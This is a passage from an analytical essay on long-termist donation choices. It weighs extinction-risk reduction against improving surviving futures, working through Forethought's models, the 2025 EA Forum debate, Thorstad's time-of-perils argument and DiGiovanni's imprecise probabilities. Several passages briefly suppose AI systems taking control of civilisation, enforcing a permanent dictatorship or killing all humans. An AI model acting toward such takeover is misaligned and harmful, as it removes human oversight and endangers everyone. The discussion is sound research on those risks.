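Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, replied with the example of childbirth. Birth takes about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during it can add decades. Grilo answered that the ratio is far more extreme for humanity, because one more year is an extremely small part of the future he had calculated. A third commenter, Larks, described a person about to be shot. A bullet takes roughly a thousandth of a second to pass through the body, and protecting the victim for that long gains about 50 years. Grilo said someone with a bullet 25 centimetres from their head has a life expectancy of a thousandth of a second, so there is no long expected life to protect.

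That reply confuses sK with K. The victim's life expectancy is short before the rescue because s is almost zero, but the value of the rescue is the 50 years the victim gets by surviving. Similarly, a civilisation in great danger can have a poor expected future and still have a great deal to gain from escaping.

Grilo also has an empirical argument. He knows of no project whose measured effects on welfare last more than a few centuries, and takes this as strong evidence against permanent effects. Cotton-Barratt suggested saving species from extinction as a counterexample, though Grilo doubted that this permanently raises anyone's welfare. Cotton-Barratt's main answer, which seems right, was that we are very bad at measuring long-run effects, so the lack of measured examples is weak evidence. Tobycrisford added that when a project's effects fade, it doesn't change how good life is for those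 alive in the distant future, or how likely they are to die out. Whether anyone is alive then can still depend on what happened today.

Grilo's claim is true of some rescues, though. If civilisation faces a 1% risk of extinction every year, its expected future is about a century, and removing this year's risk adds 1% of that, or one year. If the annual risk instead falls to one in a million after this year, the expected future is a million years, and removing this year's risk adds 10,000 years. Cotton-Barratt accepted that some of the probability moves to worlds that die out a little later, but called it wild to assume that all of it does. A donor considering a particular project can ask whether the danger would remain after the rescue. A deflected asteroid is usually gone for good, but a laboratory that narrowly avoids releasing a lethal virus may still have the virus and could release it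 later.

The way an intervention prevents a catastrophe can also change what happens afterward. A commenter called finm compared humanity to a healthy young castaway who can try a dangerous week-long voyage on a raft or wait two months for a ship. Waiting is safer but permanently damages the castaway's health. Like the world government, waiting has a higher P and a lower K in the two-part formula.

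### Survival and the risk of vast suffering

A related worry is that preventing human extinction leaves more time in which people could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. If so, a shelter that keeps a few thousand people alive through a pandemic raises s-risk, even if it doesn't make anyone crueller.

The premise is true, but it doesn't show that the shelter is harmful. Suppose that in each century civilisation has a 10% chance of dying out and a 1% chance of falling permanently into vast suffering, and otherwise has a good century. Civilisation then lasts about 9 centuries on average, and the chance that it ends in suffering is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the donor halves the chance of extinction, the average length rises to about 17 centuries and the chance of ending in suffering rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%. Good centuries and the chance of catastrophe have grown in the same proportion,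 so the sign of the total expected value hasn't changed. The total is positive in both cases if the permanent suffering is less than about a hundred times as bad as one good century is good.

The argument therefore counts against survival work only for a donor who already thinks that K is negative, or that the worlds the project saves are unusually likely to go badly. Human extinction would not end the danger of a bad future. Wild animals would go on suffering, and extinction would prevent any relief that people might one day have brought them. Another intelligent species might also evolve and create the same risks. Only the loss of all sentient life would rule out such a species for a long time, and most projects to prevent human extinction, such as pandemic shelters, have little effect on the chance of that loss.

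The argument does justify checking how each project affects both the chance of extinction and the chance of bad futures. Research aimed directly at s-risks probably changes the chance of extinction very little. Stronger international institutions could make both nuclear war and cruel dictatorships less likely, or they could make war less likely but dictatorship more likely.

### What the money buys

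The effort condition compares a, the points that a unit of effort adds to survival, with c, the points that it adds to p when used for shifting. Nobody has measured either, so donors rely on two indirect questions: how neglected the problem is (how little money and skilled work it already gets) and how tractable it is (how much progress a given increase in effort would bring).

Forethought's *Supplement* guesses that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than avoiding existential catastrophe. Most people don't want to die, and they will demand more protection as the dangers become clearer. The US government values preventing one American death at around $10 million. At that rate, the country should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in it dying. But few people care even slightly about how our descendants will use resources outside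 the solar system.

The trillion-dollar figure is weak evidence. MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, used it in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Tremlett, the host, replied that departments use the value of a life to choose between small investments, and that it doesn't make sense outside that purpose. Another participant noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. The broader point about neglectedness doesn't depend on the figure, since more people plainly work on pandemics and AI safety than on governing other star systems. But it is less convincing for shifting in general, because many people have long worked to prevent dictatorship. Forethought replies that popular fields can contain neglected problems, such as military coups that rely on AI.

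Forethought is much less hopeful about tractability, and says that if the case for improving surviving futures fails, low tractability is probably the reason. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or develop germ-killing lighting, but rules about who owns distant resources, or what rights artificial minds should have, need governments to agree. Some people would also lose out in a better future and would fight it. The neglect is a bad sign too, because it is easier to activate a desire people already have than to give them a new one. Forethought guesses that this work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival work, which would roughly cancel out its greater neglectedness. In the symposium five months earlier, MacAskill had said that the greater neglectedness outweighed the lower tractability.

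"Roughly cancel" covers a wide range. If shifting is 100 times more neglected and 10 times less tractable, a dollar removes ten times as large a share of bad futures as it would of extinction risk. If shifting is 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, a dollar removes a tenth as large a share. In the original illustration, removing a tenth of extinction risk gains 1.3 and removing a tenth of bad futures gains 2.8. Within Forethought's range, shifting could therefore be ahead by more than twenty to one or behind by more than four to one.

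The pessimistic end of the range also fits badly with one of Forethought's reasons for optimism, that tractability doesn't vary much between problems. This assumes that each doubling of resources solves an equal share of a problem, say 10% for a typical one. A problem ten times less tractable would then need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve 10%. A problem a hundred times less tractable would need a hundred doublings, which is more money than there could ever be. The first few dollars might still do some good in a field no one else had funded, but a large donor would run out of useful things to fund almost at once.

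Forethought's best evidence for optimism is the history of work on AI takeover. Ten years ago, people who wanted to reduce this risk had almost nowhere to work or donate. Early research and new organisations changed that. But it is hard to tell how typical this success is, because fields that never took off tend to be forgotten and nobody keeps a list of them.

In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), David Manheim is pessimistic about our ability to improve the futures in which we survive. He argues that the main causes of extinction are well known, and that people can reduce some of the risks by not creating them. Futures in which we survive are open-ended, and no single thing we can control determines their value. Most attempts to influence them would probably help in many plausible futures and do harm in many others, and we don't know how likely each is. There is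 also very little evidence about what works over centuries.

The most damaging of these points is that a project might do harm. Suppose it would raise p by one point in 55% of plausible futures and lower it by one point in the other 45%. Its expected effect, c, is then only a tenth of a point. Survival work can also do harm if K is negative or the project saves the wrong worlds, but the donor usually knows whether it raises or lowers s.

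In reply to Manheim, Nick Laing listed movements that did improve the future, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas, and noted that they mostly worked by changing laws and customs at the time. These are good examples of tractable reform, but none is old enough to show an effect lasting thousands of years. Derek Shiller answered the worry about persistence by arguing that past institutions decayed because people varied and unexpected events intervened, and that technology may allow us to design institutions that keep themselves going. Tyler John went further, arguing that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals could determine what happens indefinitely. Manheim said that building such agents safely is the AI alignment problem, which most people would put closer to preventing existential risk, and that powerful agents with simple goals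 would almost certainly cause human extinction.

How long a change lasts affects c as much as its size does, a point the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, but values and institutions can drift back unless something locks them in. A reform that would raise p by one point if it lasted, but has a 20% chance of lasting, is worth a fifth of a point. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. Forethought describes how a short-lived change might become permanent. A dictator who is secure for ten years could use that time to develop ways of holding power for another twenty, and within those twenty get AI systems that can enforce the regime forever. Preventing the original coup would then have a permanent effect.

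### The March 2025 debate

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money or careers, held a debate on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. *Existential Choices Debate Week* asked users how strongly they agreed that reducing the chance of "our" extinction was the better use of an additional person or dollar. The organiser's wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as a picture, without a count or an average.

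The users' reasons are more informative. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), several people said they favoured extinction work because they doubted anyone could improve surviving futures. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Others favoured improving futures because they weren't sure that survival was good. One of them thought the value of surviving futures was positive "but not robustly so", and that improving them was a safer bet if it was tractable, which he suspected it was. He and the people who doubted tractability might well agree about K and disagree only about c.

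The vote would be hard to interpret even with an average, because users were answering different questions. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore treated most work on AI risk as improving surviving futures, and voted accordingly. Another user ignored the footnote, which they thought completely changed the statement's meaning. In the symposium, finm put the chance of extinction this century, under the official definition, at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put the chance of extinction at about 90% without a global moratorium, because he doesn't think AI successors would count as life that matters morally.

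One person who criticized the week said the question had no clear practical use because few projects differ predictably along these lines. This is true of much work on AI and international institutions, which changes both the chance of survival and what survives, but less true of asteroid surveys and pandemic shelters. In a similar objection to Manheim, Maxime Riché argued that if the same projects are best for survival and for better futures, people can't also say that one kind is far more tractable than the other.

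## Judging when further risk reduction is worth little

Survival work can't remove more extinction risk than remains, and the number of bad futures similarly limits what shifting can achieve.

### What is left to gain

In the three-outcome picture, nothing is better than a certain good future, which is worth g. The whole prospect is currently worth sK, so there is g − sK left to gain. This has three parts:

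- Ending extinction risk, with the mix of surviving futures unchanged, adds xK.
- Ending bad futures, with extinction risk unchanged, adds s(1 − p)(g + b).
- Doing both adds a further x(1 − p)(g + b), because the worlds rescued from extinction then all have good futures too.

The table uses g = b = 1 and illustrative values of x and p.

| x | p | Ending extinction risk alone | Ending bad futures alone | Extra from doing both | Total |
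|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.216 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.208 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0098 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |

When p rises from 90% to 99% and x stays at 20%, ending extinction risk becomes more valuable, because nearly all the worlds saved have good futures. So a donor who becomes more confident that the future will go well has more reason to work on survival. Only a low x leaves little risk for survival work to remove. In the third row, each percentage point of survival is worth as much as in the first row, but only one point is left to gain.

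In the last row, both problems are nearly solved. Shifting can still gain about twice as much as reducing extinction risk, because turning a bad future into a good one gains 2 and preventing an extinction gains about 1.

### When to stop

A remaining gain of 0.03 sounds small, but it is 3% of something that may be vast. If a good future would contain a quadrillion happy lives, 3% of it is 30 trillion lives, and even a millionth of that is 30 million. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people with saving 1,000 people for certain. The long shot saves a million people in expectation, so expected value favours it by a thousand to one. (Someone who thinks such small chances shouldn't decide anything would stop sooner, but would need a different theory of choice.)

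A low risk is therefore not enough reason to stop funding survival. The donor should stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, whether on shifting or on something unrelated to the long-term future.

To see how much the alternative matters, suppose each halving of extinction risk costs $10 billion and K is 0.8. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% gains 0.08, and each further halving gains half as much as the one before. If spending $10 billion on shifting would gain 0.015, the donor should stop after three halvings, with x at 2.5%. If the best alternative would gain only 0.001, the donor should continue to the seventh halving, when x is about 0.16%. If each halving cost more than the last, as seems likely once the cheap measures are in place, the donor should stop sooner in both cases.

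### What governments should pay

Governments also have reason to prevent catastrophes because they kill people who are alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate how much the United States should spend for this reason alone. They combine Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI into a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That is about 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

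Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion, and about 80% of that benefit goes to Americans already alive.

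On these cautious figures, the government should keep spending to reduce the risk until a further cut of a tenth of a percentage point costs $646 billion. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost.

The estimate of 0.1 points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The estimate could be somewhat too high and the measures would still be worth funding, because they would break even at about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the decade's risk. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting their annual probability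 from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

Toby Tremlett objects in the Existential Choices symposium that the value of a statistical life is suitable only for small investments. This objection is weaker here because the investment is small for each person. The $400 billion is about $120 per American per year, and it reduces each person's annual risk of death by about 1 in 18,000. Economists often measure the value of a life from what people pay for changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000.

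None of this depends on K, so even someone who thought the long-term future was worth nothing on balance could support the spending. How much the spending helps the long-term future depends on which catastrophes it prevents. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 0.1%, so the main benefit of preventing a nuclear war would be the lives saved. His figures for AI and engineered pandemics, 10% and 3%, are estimates of existential catastrophe, from which there is no recovery.

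A government that also counted the loss of all future generations would spend far more. It might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, keep colonies of people permanently sealed underground, and cut pensions and parks to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a policy, and that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk almost as much. If governments adopted the cost-benefit policy, a donor would have less left to fund, mostly projects that barely help people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Governments now spend much less than that policy would require, so the donor shouldn't plan as if that work were already done.

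### Risk in later centuries

So far x has been a single risk, but a civilisation that survives this century faces more risk in the next. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, warns that people who multiply the chance of survival by the value of a great future may mistake this century's risk for the risk of never reaching that future. He instead adds up the expected value of each century, which he calculates by multiplying the probability of reaching it by the expected number of beings alive then and by the average value of their lives.

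Bibliographies also list this paper under Adamczewski (2017), and its treatment of risk builds on unpublished work by Ord, so the simplest version is known as the Ord-Adamczewski model. Every century that civilisation survives is worth v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4 centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

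Ending this century's risk adds exactly v in either case. K, the value of the future for a civilisation certain to survive this century, is v/r, counting this century. Ending extinction risk this century adds xK, and since x equals r, this comes to r × v/r, or v. When the risk is 20%, the donor removes 20 percentage points, each worth 0.05v. When it is 0.1%, the donor removes only a tenth of a point, but a full point would be worth 10v. Sittler quotes Ord's conclusion that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

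In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses the model to argue against people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In the model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A project that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, so lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

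Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to survival work by letting later centuries be worth more than this one, as they might be if more people are alive or people live better. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if every century is worth the same, or if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, its square or its cube. The cubic figures come from the later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, and represent a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed.

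| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth helps much more when risk is low, because a civilisation in constant danger rarely lasts long enough to benefit. Sittler considers the case in which population growth exactly offsets the risk. At 10% risk per century, this takes growth of only about 11% per century, which over 15 centuries would make the population about 4.9 times as large. Halving this century's risk would then add about 0.8 of a century at today's population over that period. (Sittler's figure of about 8.3 is ten times what his own formula gives.)

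Longer-lasting protection helps less than one might expect. Thorstad calculates that permanently cutting a risk of 20% per century by a tenth would gain only five-ninths of v. Even a permanent 90% cut would gain just 45v. Many projects' effects last much less than a century, so Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, measures time in years and lets the length of the effect vary, from five years for a law that the next government repeals to thousands of years for an asteroid shield. If annual risk is constant, a law that halves it for five years adds about two and a half years of civilisation.

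Later risk also makes shifting less valuable, since a shorter future leaves less to improve. In the Ord-Adamczewski model, making every century 10% better is worth 0.4v if r is 20%, and about 100v if r is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in both cases. In general, if this century's risk is r, the permanent improvement is worth (1 − r)/r times as much as an equal proportional cut in that risk. This ratio doesn't depend on later risk, just as the choice between the three policies doesn't depend on the size of the future.

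### The time of perils

People who think today's risk is high usually reply that it won't stay high. On this view, new technologies have given us the means to destroy ourselves before we have learned to control them, but civilisation will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils.

If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

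fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term can't exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth, and it can be very large. The table gives the value of a one-tenth cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
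|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* pairs 160v with a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16v.) So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. The paper compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

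Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, whether through greater wisdom and unity or through settling other planets. Some countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's people, so complete unity would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect, and the pessimist needs a much larger effect. Settling other planets would protect civilisation from asteroids, but Ord puts the natural risk in the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks, and an engineered plague could travel on a spaceship.

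Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. He adds that safety research can create dangerous technology too. For example, methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they don't now.

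Sittler describes two views of what causes the risk. If most of it comes from a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, a civilisation that has survived for a thousand centuries has almost certainly dealt with them, and its risk will be low from then on. Alternatively, inventing technologies might be like drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means destruction. If the urn never runs out, some risk remains however many safe balls have been drawn. Even a risk of one in a million per century would make it very unlikely that civilisation lasts a billion years. If the urn does run out, civilisation may still be unlikely to survive until then. With 500 dangerous technologies to come, each carrying a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is less than 1%.

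Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass, but his conclusion requires near certainty that it won't pass soon. Suppose a donor gives only a 1% chance to the best case in the table, in which risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7v, 17 times what the constant-risk model implies. Even being 99% sure that the danger won't pass soon would take stronger evidence than anyone has. *High risk, low reward* also leaves out the possibility that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent that can manage the risks.

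### Whether a good future is good enough

When x is 1% and p is 99%, only 0.03 is left to gain, but that calculation counts every future with a value above zero as a success. A permanently mediocre society and a magnificent one both count towards g. If the average good future is worth 1 and the best feasible future is worth 10, turning all the good futures into the best feasible one would add about 8.8, nearly 300 times as much as ending both extinction risk and bad futures. If the gap between the average good future and the best feasible one is large enough, the remaining risk reduction can be worth little by comparison, even though it is worth a great deal in absolute terms.

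Forethought's Surviving and Flourishing model measures this gap directly. It multiplies S, the probability that nothing this century makes the future almost worthless, by F, the expected value of the future if nothing does. Value is scaled so that the best feasible future, which Forethought places at the 99.99th percentile of what one thinks might happen, is 100%. "Almost worthless" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero. S is stricter than s because it excludes worlds where people survive in a permanent society of almost no value.

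The earlier comparison of points with proportions used this model's main example, in which S is 80% and F is 10%. In that example, raising F by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising S by one percentage point, and removing 1% of F's shortfall is worth 36 times as much as removing 1% of S's.

Forethought also gives a range of figures that it considers reasonable:

| S | F | Gain from one point of F, relative to one point of S | Gain from 1% of F's shortfall, relative to 1% of S's |
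|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

Forethought leans towards the high end of the range, estimating that the problem of mediocre futures is roughly 100 times as large as the problem of survival. The higher ratios come mainly from low values of F, so they depend on whether most futures in which we survive would fall so far short.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought argues that a future society could be free, peaceful and rich and still miss most of the value it could have had because it made one serious moral mistake. It might mistreat artificial minds, leave most of space unused, or create the wrong number of people. On a view that adds up everyone's happiness, a small population of very happy people would miss almost all the value that a vast population could have had. On some other views, creating the vast population would be the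 mistake. If the value of the future is a product of many such factors, doing badly on any one of them makes the whole future much less valuable.

If there are five factors and society gets each of them 60% right, the product is only about 8%. With twenty factors, it is about 0.004%. At S = 80%, the last column of the table would be about 47 with five factors and over 100,000 with twenty. Yet perfecting one factor raises F by two-thirds in both cases, which is worth about 2.7 times as much as ending the whole 20% risk to survival. The extra fifteen factors make the shortfall look far more important without making any given reform more valuable relative to survival. A donor should therefore not treat a ratio like 9,801 as a measure of what a project could achieve. (How tractable the shortfall is has to be judged separately.)

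The result also changes if the factors are linked. Suppose there are five all-or-nothing questions, and society has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the answers are independent, society gets all five right only about 3% of the time. If all five answers depend on whether society has good judgement, it gets everything right half the time and everything wrong the other half, so most futures would be either excellent or nearly worthless.

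### Whether futures are nearly all-or-nothing

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Forethought states this more precisely as Dichotomy, the claim that whatever we do, the future's value will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high figure. If that were true, there would be little point in trying to make good futures slightly better, and Maxipok would be close to right.

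Dichotomy still wouldn't favour reducing extinction risk in particular. If that risk is 1% and half of surviving futures are nearly worthless, making those futures excellent would add about 100 times as much expected value as eliminating extinction risk. Reducing extinction risk is better only if extinction is the main reason the future might be worthless.

One argument for Dichotomy is that decent societies improve over time until they are close to ideal. Forethought compares this to gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough to a planet. A society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might be drawn towards 90% in the same way. But a dictator who never died could learn what was right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

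A better version of the argument is that people get less and less from spending more on themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more of it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what they spend on themselves, plus a thousandth of what they spend on a moral cause. Someone with 1,000 units or less would spend everything on themselves. Someone with a million would spend only 1,000 on themselves and give 999,000 to the cause. So if people in the future are extremely rich, they could spend nearly all their resources on doing good even if they only weakly want to.

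This doesn't show that they would do good. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest, they may compete forever, even though winning would satisfy any one of them. The moral cause could also be mistaken, such as covering planets with temples.

Another argument is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that every future that doesn't aim at it is worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought's test is whether the best uses are more than a thousand times as good, per unit of resources, as the average of the other likely uses that have positive value. Showing that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless wouldn't establish this, because people aim for particular results. General Motors makes cars, for example, even though almost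 no possible arrangements of matter are cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests some experiences are far more intense than most, but it doesn't establish a factor of a thousand. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Forethought also asks whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years of neutral experience. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best. But they may just be unable to imagine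 it. Forethought is undecided, which seems right.

Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other, the future could achieve anywhere from almost none to all of the possible value, because different groups may control different shares of the resources. If a tenth of all resources go to the best use and the rest go to uses a thousandth as good, the future achieves about 10% of the possible value. Forethought suggests that such a division might be permanent, because the distance between stars would make settled star systems easy to defend.

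A donor may be able to influence the shares. Raising the best group's share from 10% to 11% adds about one point to F. With S at 80% and F at 10%, that is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by eight points, although it prevents no catastrophe. The argument holds only if power remains divided. If one group ended up controlling everything, the future could still be all-or-nothing, depending on which group it was.

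A donor who is unsure about Dichotomy should give some weight to improvements that would be useless if it were true. For example, if the donor thinks Dichotomy is 60% likely, a project that would add 5 points to F if Dichotomy were false still adds 2 points in expectation. One objection is that the donor should act as if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, since much more is at stake if it is. Forethought replies that the same reasoning would favour a view on which the best use is 100,000 times better, and then one on which it is ten billion times better. It would be unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident in each view than in the one before, so the donor would always end up acting on the most extreme view.

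## Choosing when the value of survival is unknown

Suppose a donor thinks good and bad futures are equally large (g = b = 1) and survival is 80% likely, but can only say that p is between 40% and 90%. That range includes the break-even probability of 50%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth between −0.002 and +0.008, so the donor can't tell whether asteroid surveys do good or harm. Shifting probability from bad futures to good ones by raising p one percentage point is worth 0.016 anywhere in that range.

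A donor who is uncertain about p can still value survival by averaging over the range. If the donor thinks every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 65%, and a point of survival is worth 0.003, just as it would be if p were known to be 65%. But the donor may have no good reason to weight the range one way instead of another. Leaning towards the low end, with an average of 48%, makes a point of survival worth −0.0004, while an average of 80% makes it worth +0.006. If the evidence fits both weightings equally well, the donor can't use it to choose between them.

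### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers respond by representing a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set contains every probability that the evidence allows. The donor then calculates the expected value of each option under every probability in the set. On a strict rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

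If neither option passes this test, the two are incomparable, not equally good. A small bonus to one of two equally good options would make it better. But adding a bonus of 0.001 to a point of survival only shifts its range to between −0.001 and +0.009, so it is still neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

If a unit of effort produces one point of either kind, then under maximality the donor should choose shifting. Survival work gains at most 0.008, so shifting is better across the whole range. This remains true as long as survival work produces less than twice as many points as shifting. The next table assumes that it produces five times as many.

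| Use of one unit of effort | Gain if p is 40% | Gain if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lowering x | −0.010 | +0.040 |
| Shifting | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Half on each | +0.003 | +0.028 |

Shifting is now better than doing nothing, but neither shifting nor survival work is better than the other. Shifting is sure to do some good, but under maximality this is no reason to prefer it, as DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third post in a series. Survival work might do harm, but it might also do far more good than shifting.

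Maximality can be too strict. If p were between 49.9% and 90%, a point of survival would be worth between −0.00002 and +0.008, and the rule would still not favour survival work over doing nothing. Yet the work would do harm on average only if the donor put more than 99.7% of the weight on the lowest value. DiGiovanni replies that averaging over the set brings back the arbitrary weights that the donor was trying to avoid. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists replies to his series, including two aimed at the maximality rule itself. The objection that maximality is too strict is weaker for the values in the table, where survival work does harm on average if the donor is more than 80% sure of the low value of p.

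### Whether shifting escapes the problem

We can rely on the figure of 0.016 only because shifting is defined as moving probability from bad futures to good ones. A real project only aims to do this, and DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. First, the intended change might not be an improvement. Second, the project might fail to cause that change, or might cause other changes that outweigh it.

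Deflecting an asteroid found by a survey reliably prevents the impact, but the donor doesn't know whether the future it saves is worth having. Shifting a bad future to a good one is certainly an improvement, but the donor may not know how to do it. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a campaign for the welfare of artificial minds. It could prevent terrible mistreatment, but public sympathy could also make it easier for hostile AI systems to take control.

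David Manheim's worry that a project might lower p instead of raising it is more serious when the odds of each are unknown. If a project will either raise or lower p by one percentage point, and the chance that it raises p is anywhere from 45% to 65%, its expected value is between −0.0016 and +0.0048, so it has the same problem as the asteroid survey.

Side effects on extinction risk matter less if the main effect is reliable, because even when p is 90%, raising it by one percentage point makes up for lowering the probability of survival by about two.

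Shifting avoids the uncertainty about K only by depending more heavily on c, the number of points by which the effort changes p. This can still be worthwhile, because historians can gather evidence about c, such as whether term limits have made coups less common, while nobody can observe the next million years, on which K depends. It is harder to know whether an effect observed over decades will last.

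### The argument for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni thinks the problem affects every attempt to improve the world as a whole. He uses the term "unawareness" for people's inability to list all the possible consequences of an action or to describe precisely the ones they can list. For example, "a permanent world government" covers both kind and cruel regimes. If the kind version is worth +1 and the cruel one −1, and the evidence allows any probability from 20% to 80% for the kind version, the expected value is anywhere from −0.6 to +0.6.

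Splitting the category further helps only a little, because each new category contains a similar range. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of, and the ones people do think of aren't a random sample. Someone who wants to act may notice more reasons to act, while someone who fears blame may notice more reasons not to. DiGiovanni sees no way to measure the net bias or correct for it.

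His worked example is research on keeping AI systems under control. He considers four outcomes: AI systems with their own aims settle space, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. In one version, the research makes the AI outcome two percentage points less likely and the benevolent one a point more likely. Nearly all of the remaining point goes to "something else", which is worth zero. If the AI outcome is worth 0.7 and the benevolent one 2.0, the research raises expected value by 0.0058. If humans are stubborn about philosophy and the benevolent outcome is worth only 0.2, the research lowers expected value by 0.0122.

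DiGiovanni says that he deliberately pulled the numbers "out of thin air" because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But ranges he chose himself can't show that the evidence allows both positive and negative values. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. He thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. The three disagree about how wide the range should be, and a donor with a narrower range can have imprecise beliefs and still conclude that K is positive, for example if they think p is between 55% and 90%.

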